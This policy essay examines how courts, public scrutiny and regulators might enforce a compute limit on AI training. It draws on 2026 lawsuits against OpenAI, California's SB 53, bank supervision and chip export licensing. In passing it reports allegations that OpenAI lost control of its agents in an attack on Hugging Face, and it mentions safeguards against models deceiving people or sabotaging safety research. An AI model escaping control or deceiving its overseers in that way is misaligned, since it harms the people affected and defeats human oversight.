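The German constitution has contained a "debt brake" since 2009, which limited the federal government's deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP after adjusting for booms and recessions. Parliament could suspend it in an emergency, and did so during the pandemic. About €60 billion of the emergency borrowing it authorised for 2021 remained unused. Early in 2022, a new government moved this sum to a climate fund to spend in later years, but counted the debt against 2021, when the limit didn't apply.

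Members of parliament from the opposition Christian Democrats challenged the transfer. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void, and the climate fund immediately lost €60 billion. The judges held that the government had not adequately explained what the spending had to do with the pandemic, and that it couldn't save one year's emergency borrowing for later years. The government had also passed the budget for 2021 after the year was over.

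The government then declared an emergency for 2023 to cover borrowing it had already done. Quarrels over later budgets helped break up the coalition in November 2024. In March 2025, two-thirds majorities in both chambers amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the limit and to allow a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects. The Christian Democrats, who had won the court case and then an election, led the change.

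The court was strict, but politicians loosened the rule sixteen months later. They needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers and had to defend the change openly. Congress could loosen a compute limit much more easily, by passing an ordinary statute.

British judges have ruled against their government twice over climate policy, with milder consequences. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers must prepare policies that will meet carbon budgets, which are five-year limits on the country's greenhouse gas emissions. In July 2022 the High Court found the government's strategy unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for 2033 to 2037, but they hadn't told the minister who approved the strategy. The report to Parliament also left out required details.

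The government wrote a second plan, and the campaign groups Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project sued again. In May 2024 the court found this plan unlawful too, because the minister had assumed every policy would succeed in full and officials hadn't given him enough information about the risks. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

Ministers had not yet exceeded the budgets, so the courts had no overshoot to punish, and a minister who lost had to write another plan. The judges asked what the minister knew and what he told Parliament, and avoided deciding whether the policies were good enough. A court that worked this way could be strict with a developer that filed an incomplete compute disclosure, but it would probably be reluctant to decide whether a disputed experiment was safety research.

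### Judges don't go looking for breaches

The German and British judges acted because somebody brought them a well-prepared case. *Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) argues that judges can be less motivated enforcers than regulators. Finding out whether a company has broken a complicated rule takes effort, and a judge earns the same salary whether or not she makes it. Governments avoid rewarding judges for convictions because they want judges to be impartial. They can reward regulators for catching violators, which makes regulators search harder but may also lead them to punish innocent companies.

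"Coase versus the Coasians" compares the stock markets of Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s. In Poland, a highly motivated regulator enforced securities law strictly, and the market grew quickly. The Czech government took a hands-off approach, and its market stagnated. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much, but the argument about motivation is convincing without it. The protections that make a judge hard to pressure also give her little reason to read through a developer's job logs.

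In an American court, however, the plaintiff does most of the investigating. State attorneys general, who are usually elected, can win votes by suing an unpopular company. Campaign groups have their own reasons to work hard on a case. By autumn 2026 both were suing AI companies.

### The lawsuits of 2026

The plaintiffs in these suits rely mainly on laws against unfair or deceptive business practices and on *public nuisance*, an old legal idea covering conduct that endangers the public or interferes with its rights. None of the suits accuses a company of exceeding a compute limit, because no such limit exists.

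**Florida.** Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) began as a case about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children, after prosecutors read the chat logs of a man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. It makes claims under a state law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, as well as claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Standing, the legal right to bring a complaint, isn't much of an obstacle because the trade practices law authorises the attorney general to sue.

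On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists his requests. The broadest would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and third-party approval. This would amount to a licensing requirement for training, which Congress has not enacted. He also wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop calling it safe and reliable.

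Much of the evidence Florida Attorney General Uthmeier cites in asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI comes from OpenAI itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, he quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that the company should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can control them. He also quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports Uthmeier's argument that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" such an order. If he wins by using OpenAI's own statements, other companies may say less about their risks.

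OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that rules should cover the whole industry. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

**The eight states.** On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Seven of the eight are Republicans. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that they filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases. As in Florida, state consumer protection laws give them the right to sue. Most of the allegations concern harm to young users and misleading claims about safety, but Arizona also accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the attacks that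 followed.

The states want civil penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). There is no agreed test for this yet, so a judge who granted the order would have to choose one or leave the ban in place indefinitely. The suits appeared to be at an early stage on 4 December, when *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) discussed them.

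On 12 November four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair business practices by building systems that they admit they can't reliably control.

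Standing is a harder question here. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance. But the companies will surely argue that money a campaign group spends on campaigning doesn't count as a loss.

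The groups want the court to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. The court does not seem to have ruled yet. In an earlier case, anonymous users asked a federal court in 2023 to temporarily halt OpenAI's commercial development, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, but the company carried on.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did, despite the state's reliance on AI money. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the same unfair competition law and on public nuisance, but he doesn't have to show a loss of his own. He says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered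 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The court has not yet tested the allegations.

Oregon has also sued OpenAI, but Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* reports that the state is demanding at least $2 billion and honest marketing, not a halt to development.

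Three of these four attempts to restrict development target OpenAI alone. Courts can generally bind only the parties before them, so an order against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to train. The nonprofits avoid this by suing five companies at once, but they are asking one judge in San Francisco to set policy for most of the American industry, which she might well prefer to leave to Congress.

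### How a court would handle a compute breach

A statutory compute limit would make these cases much easier, because a plaintiff would only have to prove that the company exceeded the limit, not that training a model is unfair or a nuisance. But courts are slow even when the question is fairly narrow.

| Dispute | Start | Judgment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UK climate strategy | Strategy, October 2021 | July 2022 | 9 months |
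| Second UK climate plan | Plan, March 2023 | May 2024 | 13 months |
| German climate fund | Budget, early 2022 | November 2023 | About 21 months |
| US competition case against Meta | Lawsuit, December 2020 | November 2025 | Nearly 5 years |

All four judgments would have come long after a month-long training run ended. Batt and Dinçer (2025) explain in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that the judge in the competition case relied partly on how much social media had changed since the government sued. A developer could similarly argue that the model at issue was obsolete by the time of the trial.

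Defendants can add to the delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, OpenAI moved Florida's case to a federal court on 2 July, arguing that one claim depended on federal law. The judge sent it back about ten weeks later, as Dickerson (2026) reported on 14 September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. A developer could have finished two of these month-long runs in that time.

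A temporary injunction is the obvious way to stop a training run in time, since judges can grant one within days in an emergency. Florida argues that it need only show a "clear legal right" to the injunction, which it can do by showing that it is likely to win the case. That is hard under a broad law on unfair practices, but would be fairly easy if audited logs recorded a company's compute use above a statutory cap. Someone would still have to discover the run before it finished. With disclosures every two weeks, a prompt auditor might discover a month-long run about halfway through.

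Few judges know how to convert chip-hours between types of chip or tell pretraining from reinforcement learning. They can appoint experts, but the experts available may have worked for the defendant or hope to. It would be better for the law to set the chip ratios and define the categories in advance, so that judges don't have to. Kelemen and Teo's evidence on clear rules also suggests this.

Getting the evidence may be harder than understanding it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that California had subpoena powers and still complains that OpenAI sent "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A campaign group would have even less evidence. If the law required companies to keep audited logs and counted unexplained chip-hours against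 them, withholding records would no longer help the defendant.

In an ordinary American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a breach is more likely than not. The company in the earlier example, which reports 14 per cent under a 15 per cent cap, should win if the audit's errors are equally likely in both directions, and lose if they are all under-reporting. The outcome would depend on which assumption the judge or jury believed. Even assuming that all the errors are under-reporting would not support the prison sentences that Sanders and Casar propose, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

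When plaintiffs do win, the sums can be large. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of state law, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million, and the court later ordered it to pay another $567 million to address a public nuisance. But these penalties grow with the number of violations. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and a single forbidden training run might count as only one. That fine would be tiny compared with the $2 billion gain in the earlier worked example. A compute law would need its own penalties, perhaps based on the excess FLOP or on what the company spent on the run.

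An injunction can be tougher, because a judge can impose escalating fines on a company that defies it. But its reach may be limited. The law behind Florida's motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that a Florida injunction could stop development elsewhere. A federal limit would largely solve this problem within the United States.

A court might also order a company to delete the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. But Everalbum had agreed to this in a settlement, and no hospital depended on the models. A judge deciding whether to order the deletion of a system with millions of users would be tempted to go easy on the company, much as Dewatripont and Maskin's bank was with its borrower,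 even if her job were secure.

The judge might never have to decide the case, because most American civil cases end in settlements, and the plaintiff usually negotiates the terms. An attorney general who wanted credit for a victory before the next election could accept a modest payment and a promise to improve, even if the judge would have been much stricter.

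## What can public scrutiny enforce?

Public scrutiny can punish both violators and the enforcers who go easy on them. If an attorney general settles a case for a small penalty, voters can see that and may hold it against her at the next election. The company may also lose customers or staff, even though the case is over.

Public scrutiny works only if people find out about a violation, understand it, and enough of them act on it. Suppose a restaurant kitchen fails a hygiene inspection. The inspector has to post the score where passers-by will read it, they have to know that 1 out of 5 is bad, and enough of them have to eat somewhere else. If the score stays in a filing cabinet, or the town has only one restaurant, the owner has little reason to clean the kitchen. With compute limits, the fact to publish is how much compute a company used, and the people who might punish it for breaking the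 limit are voters, customers, staff, investors and officials.

### One press release, 210 inspections

Some of the best evidence that publicity deters violations comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, adopted a national policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever a penalty exceeded $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest.

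In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer that OSHA fined $39,000 is probably much like one it fined $41,000, except that OSHA publicised only the larger fine. OSHA hadn't told the public about the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it. If workplaces near the publicised employer then became safer than those near the other, the press release was probably the cause.

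Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that an OSHA press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. An earlier draft (2017) put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both estimates are large.

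The number is so large because a news story reaches many employers at once, while OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 per cent of workplaces in a year. An agency enforcing a compute limit would have only a handful of large companies to watch and could inspect them all, so publicising a breach would save it much less effort.

Publicity also led employers to improve a lot in areas with strong unions, but not at all in areas with weak ones. This suggests that they feared their workers' reaction more than another inspection, because inspectors could visit either kind of area. AI researchers mostly don't have unions, but they may have similar bargaining power because they are hard to replace and can often get an offer from a rival.

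OSHA had inspected these employers, found violations and fined them before any reporter heard about them, which probably matters. Johnson cites research on American environmental inspections, which found that inspections reduced violations across the state when they ended in a fine but had no detectable effect otherwise.

### Watchdogs that can't punish

Fiscal councils are a better test of whether publicity works without punishment. A fiscal council is a public body of experts that assesses a government's budget and forecasts, and often says whether the government is keeping to its own borrowing rules. It usually can't block spending or fine the government for it. In *Debunking fiscal alchemy*, Beetsma and Debrun model how a council could instead have influence through elections. Voters in their model can't observe how competent politicians are, which leads to excessive deficits. Independent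 analysis can help voters tell good budgets from bad ones.

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent fiscal councils*, studied how well this works. They used an International Monetary Fund dataset that listed 39 councils in 2016, two thirds of them set up after 2007. Their statistical tests cover only European Union countries, where comparable figures exist.

Governments with a fiscal council forecast their budgets more accurately. Beetsma and colleagues estimate that a council reduces the average error by about 1 per cent of GDP, or roughly two thirds of its usual size. Governments with councils also kept closer to their limits on deficits and spending, again by about 1 per cent of GDP. If that is right, a council would bring a government heading for a deficit of 4 per cent just about into line with a 3 per cent limit. Councils made no clear difference to compliance with limits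 on total debt, which depends heavily on earlier governments and on bad luck.

Much of the improvement seems to come from better forecasts. When Beetsma and colleagues accounted for forecasting errors, a council's remaining effect on compliance was not statistically significant. A finance minister who wants to borrow too much can justify it with an overly optimistic growth forecast, and a council makes that harder. For compute, this suggests that an outside body should check a company's plans before a training run as well as its records afterwards.

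A country may set up a council because its politicians have already decided to be careful, and Beetsma and colleagues say cause and effect are particularly hard to separate here. They also warn that pressure from a council could encourage creative accounting that their figures would miss.

A fiscal council also needs protection from the government it criticises. Hungary's began work in 2009 with a professional staff. It criticised the new government's budget plans in 2010, and parliament took away its funding at the end of that year, so it lost its analysts. The council that replaced it has three members, including the governor of the central bank and the head of the state audit office. It has more formal power than the old one, because the constitution that took effect in 2012 requires its consent to the budget. But a council without its own analysts has to rely heavily on other people's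 figures when it decides whether to object.

So publicity worked when someone with access to the facts compared them with a clear standard and the findings reached people who could penalise the offender. The critic also needed protection from those it criticised. Hungary's first council had the access and the standard but not that protection, and it lost its budget.

### What California makes AI companies publish

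California's SB 53 relies heavily on publicity. The largest developers must follow their published safety frameworks and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They report serious safety incidents to a state office, not to the public. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

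The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking this law. Its first complaint, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and the watchdog said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that the wording was ambiguous and that only models able to work alone for long periods needed the safeguards. OpenAI said this model couldn't do so, but acknowledged having no definitive test for that ability.

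A second complaint, in September, was much easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a framework that promised to rate each new model's risk from tier one to tier three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports for the next three releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can confirm this by reading the reports. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53. It assessed the models under another of its own frameworks, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

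After the first complaint, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise on AI, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). After the summer, he announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents but doesn't mention the missing tiers. When Bonta sued in November, the title page of his complaint cited the laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53.

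He may have had good reasons, since the older laws let him ask a judge to change how OpenAI works and a $1 million fine would have little effect on a company that size. But his office doesn't have to explain why it hasn't acted, so outsiders can't tell whether it is still investigating the missing tiers, disagrees with the Midas Project or is being lenient.

### Who would make a violator pay?

Employees are the most likely to know about a breach. Suppose 50 people at a company know that a training run is over the limit, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will report it is 64 per cent. If only five people know, the chance is 10 per cent. A company could therefore protect itself by telling fewer people, though that would be difficult with a large run that needs many engineers. In practice, employees wouldn't decide independently,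 because they would have the same managers and the same fear of losing their jobs, and perhaps shares that would fall in value if the news came out.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who handle the risk of serious incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a violation to the authorities or to their managers, and they can sue if they suffer retaliation. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips may be the first to notice that a run is too large, but she might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would probably protect her if she told a state agency that her employer was breaking a statute. Neither law gives her a clear right to take the company's records to a newspaper.

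Staff can also put pressure on a company or government without revealing a secret, as over 1,000 did in their open letter on pacing in July. They didn't accuse a particular company of breaking a rule, so the letter couldn't punish a violator, but it could still influence officials. Bonta and other attorneys general cited warnings from insiders, as well as the recent incidents, when they asked Congress for immediate action on AI. Wiblin thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress.

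Wiblin, who doesn't name the pollster, reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. But voters can worry about the speed of AI without knowing whom to punish for a particular breach. Wiblin guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the Republicans in November, and a senator can lose the argument on an issue that ranks that low with voters and still be re-elected.

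Customers avoid a dirty restaurant because it may make them ill. They have less reason to leave a company that breaks a compute limit, since they probably get a better model. Some would leave on principle, and more might leave if they feared a court would order the company to withdraw the model.

Investors have a similar conflict. If they expect a forbidden training run to add $20 billion to a company's value and fines to take away $2 billion, they stand to gain from the breach. Bondholders, by contrast, worry when a state borrows too much. Shareholders would punish the company only if they expected penalties from others to outweigh the gain.

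Anthropic's share offering may still help with disclosure. Shareholders can sue a listed company over important false statements, so its executives would risk a lawsuit by publishing a false compute figure. They risk less by promising nothing. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that its call for pacing doesn't describe its own plans, so an investor could hardly claim to have been misled if it sped up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Public shareholders seem unlikely to make him put that concern first.

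### Could an outsider spot a breach?

None of this pressure works unless someone discovers the violation. At present, an outsider probably couldn't show from published information that a company had exceeded a compute limit, except perhaps if it had done so by a very large amount.

Suppose the limit on a training run is 10^26 FLOP. The rule of thumb requires the number of parameters and tokens, which the leading companies mostly no longer publish. If an expert guesses that a new model has between 0.5 and 2 trillion parameters and was trained on between 10 and 40 trillion tokens, the training compute could be anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The company might have used less than a third of the limit or nearly five times the limit.

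Buildings are easier to watch. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts might hold about 70,000 H100s, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A journalist could work that out from a planning application and estimate that the site could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six weeks. But she couldn't tell from the power lines whether the chips were being used for one training run or to answer customers' questions.

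The share of compute that a company uses for each purpose is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*, on the small news site Tokenfeed, says that Florida's lawsuit accuses the company of using only 1 to 2 per cent of its compute for safety. That accusation could be true even if OpenAI kept its promise. If its stock of chips had grown tenfold since then, 20 per cent of the old stock would be 2 per cent of the new one. Outsiders don't know how large the stock is or how it has been used, so they can't tell whether OpenAI kept its word.

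SB 53 doesn't fill this gap because it doesn't require companies to publish how much compute they use. Regular audited disclosures, such as VCAD, would fill it. If the cap were 15 per cent and a company reported 17 per cent, any reader could see that it had exceeded the cap, just as readers of OpenAI's safety reports can see that tiers are missing.

Companies may fight such a duty in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, arguing that its datasets are valuable because they are secret. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, but warns that xAI's appeal could weaken transparency laws across the country. A developer could argue much the same about its compute, since the figures would show rivals how much it was investing in research.

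A compute breach is also less likely to come to light than a hack. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. When a company runs a forbidden experiment on its own chips, there is no victim to report it.

### Scrutiny after the headlines

Even if a breach became public, people might soon lose interest. BP's sales volumes and margins fell significantly after the 2010 oil spill, in which 11 workers died, but the research Johnson cites covers only the weeks afterward. California's record with OpenAI is not reassuring either. The missing risk tiers led to no visible action, while the attack on Hugging Face led to a lawsuit in about four months. A breach of a compute limit would probably be more like the missing tiers, since it would appear as a number in a report that is higher than it should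 be.

This is a serious problem if the public is the only enforcer. It matters less if another enforcer can impose the penalty and the public only has to make leniency embarrassing for long enough that it does. In the earlier example, an agency detects 80 per cent of breaches but, because of political pressure, imposes its $10 billion fine on only one in six of the violators it catches. The expected fine is 0.8 × 1/6 × $10 billion = $1.33 billion, which is too low to deter a developer with $2 billion to gain. Suppose a public outcry raises the chance that a detected violator is fined by 25 percentage points, to about 42 per cent, because officials don't want to be seen doing nothing. The expected fine rises to $3.33 billion, and the developer complies.

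Now suppose this effect halves every three months. The fine then deters only if the agency decides the case within a little under five months of the breach becoming public. All the court cases compared earlier took at least nine months. The numbers in this example are invented, but it suggests that an enforcer's speed may matter as much as the strength of the outcry.

It would help if a compute law gave the agency 60 days to impose the fine or publish its reasons for not doing so. Some governments must similarly follow their fiscal council's view or explain publicly why they disagree, although Beetsma and colleagues report mixed results so far. The agency would sometimes make mistakes in its hurry, so the company would need a way to appeal. Regular disclosures would also give reporters a new story whenever a company was still over its cap, though later stories would probably get less prominent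 coverage.

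## Do licensing agencies and supervisors stay strict?

Unlike a judge or a newspaper, an agency can look for breaches every working day. But its staff deal with the same companies year after year, rely on them for information, and report to politicians who may want those companies to do well. American bank supervision offers unusually good evidence on whether supervisors stay strict under these pressures, because two sets of supervisors have applied the same rules to the same banks, and one has been more lenient.

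### One bank, two examiners

A bank chartered by a US state has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is either the Federal Reserve, the central bank, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Since the mid-1990s the state and federal supervisors have mostly taken turns examining the bank, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for small banks. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble), covering the bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, cash and exposure to markets. A bad rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can stop it from opening branches or merging.

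Congress introduced the rotation to cut paperwork, but it also makes it possible to compare supervisors. Banks normally choose their supervisor by choosing their charter, and a weak bank may choose a lenient one. Under the rotation, the schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation to compare federal and state ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

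Federal examiners made most of the downgrades in ratings, and state examiners made most of the upgrades. If they were equally strict, each group would have made about half of both.

| Federal agency that alternates with the state | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| Both together | 62% | 45% |

The federal share of downgrades to 3 or worse, which signal real concern, was 69 per cent. The gap was widest in the management score, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

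Banks also held a little more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit in the periods after a federal examination, but they did not lend less. Some started putting their accounts in order in the two quarters before the federal examiners were due.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the states' leniency. The best supported is that state supervisors worry about the local economy. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 per cent wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, so state supervisors were most lenient in downturns, when banks most needed supervision.

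States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, also came closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the third explanation, corruption. States with more corruption convictions of officials weren't more lenient with banks, and states whose examiners often left for jobs in finance were stricter. They interpret those job moves as a sign that the examiners were good. The examiners probably were good, but the rate of moves also reflects how tempted they were to favor a future employer, so it can't rule out that a few did. States were also more lenient with larger banks, which pay them higher fees. Larger banks employ more people and are harder to understand, so this finding fits all three explanations.

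Leniency seems to have done harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were also more likely to get into severe trouble later, by about 40 per cent for each standard deviation of the gap. But lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random, and a local slump could cause both soft ratings and failures. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in their 2013 manuscript that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" regulation, but in the version published in 2014 they wrote only that it "may" do so.

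Sharing the work also weakened the stricter supervisor. Before the rotation, both supervisors examined a bank in every round. Once they began to alternate, state banks got better ratings than similar banks outside the scheme. A strict compute agency that took turns with a lenient one would probably lose some of its effect in the same way.

A federal examiner can be strict with a bank in Ohio because the bank's troubles hardly affect the national economy. No American agency would be that detached from the leading AI companies, because their troubles would affect the national economy. A federal compute regulator might be about as reluctant to punish OpenAI as Ohio's banking department is to punish a bank that employs many people in Cleveland.

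### Supervisors with an obligation to act

Another way to deal with a lenient supervisor is to remove its discretion over whether to act. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, reviewed 72 cases of bank supervision. Its report, *Bank Supervision*, concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of them. The report recommended "tripwires", specific unsafe practices that would oblige supervisors to act quickly and forcefully.

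Congress passed such a law the same year, but based the mandatory part on capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. The rule, called *prompt corrective action*, sorts banks into five categories. During the 2008 crisis, a bank whose capital fell below 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets had to limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. Below 6 per cent, supervisors had to impose harsher measures. Once a bank's equity fell to about 2 per cent of its total assets, supervisors normally had 90 days to take control of it or justify an alternative.

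From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks weakened enough to trigger the rule. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every one that failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, the losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never triggered the rule. More than 300 banks failed in the crisis, at a cost of almost $60 billion.

The trigger came late because capital is one of the last figures to show that a bank is in trouble. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in loans and $100 million in capital, a ratio of 10 per cent, and borrowers stop repaying $50 million of the loans. Until the bank writes those loans off, its ratio stays at 10 per cent and the law requires no action. Once it does, it has $50 million in capital against $950 million in loans, or 5.3 per cent. The bank has then gone straight from the healthiest category to one of the worst, and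 nobody is likely to want to invest in it.

Supervisors usually knew a bank was in trouble before it hit the capital trigger. More than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, on average for over a year. Another section of the 1991 law allowed supervisors to act on poor management or bad loans but did not require them to. GAO found that they often took no enforcement action, or took it in the last days before the bank failed or hit the capital trigger. The central bank's own inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the capital rule properly, and that its design and the speed of the slump had limited its effect. So supervisors mostly did what the law required, but were lenient when it left them a choice.

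A mandatory penalty for exceeding a compute limit could work sooner, because logs record chip-hours within days. It could still come too late if it applied only to finished training runs. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change the capital rule, and one popular option was to add an earlier trigger. A compute rule might similarly require a run to stop for inspection once it has used 80 per cent of its allowance.

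### Selling chips to China

Unlike bank supervisors, who look for breaches, a licensing agency decides beforehand who may proceed. The US export controls on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has run since 2022, are the closest thing to a working compute licence. BIS's record so far mainly shows how readily it grants permission.

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that the company had weakened to stay within earlier limits. The government relented that summer, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from such chip sales to China. The deal was legally awkward, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids charging for licence applications. It also raised little money, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

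In December 2025, after a meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such exports, but from January 2026 it considered each application on its merits, subject to the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. The government charged a 25 per cent tariff on chips that entered the country on their way to China, which gave it a share of the revenue without an export tax. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* describes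 the tariff as a cut of the revenue.

By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips that companies had applied to export, according to Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. At the speeds assumed earlier, the approved chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three or four days if they were all in one place. The November rule on overseas data centres, by comparison, requires a licence at about 760 H100s.

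Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the approvals included 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD, based on data that a House committee released in November. The Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of companies with links to China's military in January 2025, and it added the other three in June 2026, after the approvals. That list doesn't forbid exports, so BIS broke no rule, but it approved all 150,000 chips Tencent asked for.

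BIS did refuse large requests. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, and Head Topics reports that BIS turned down applications from Alibaba and ByteDance for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in South-East Asia. Still, an approval rate of a quarter is weak evidence of strictness, because applicants may ask for more than they expect to get and we don't know what a strict licensor would have approved.

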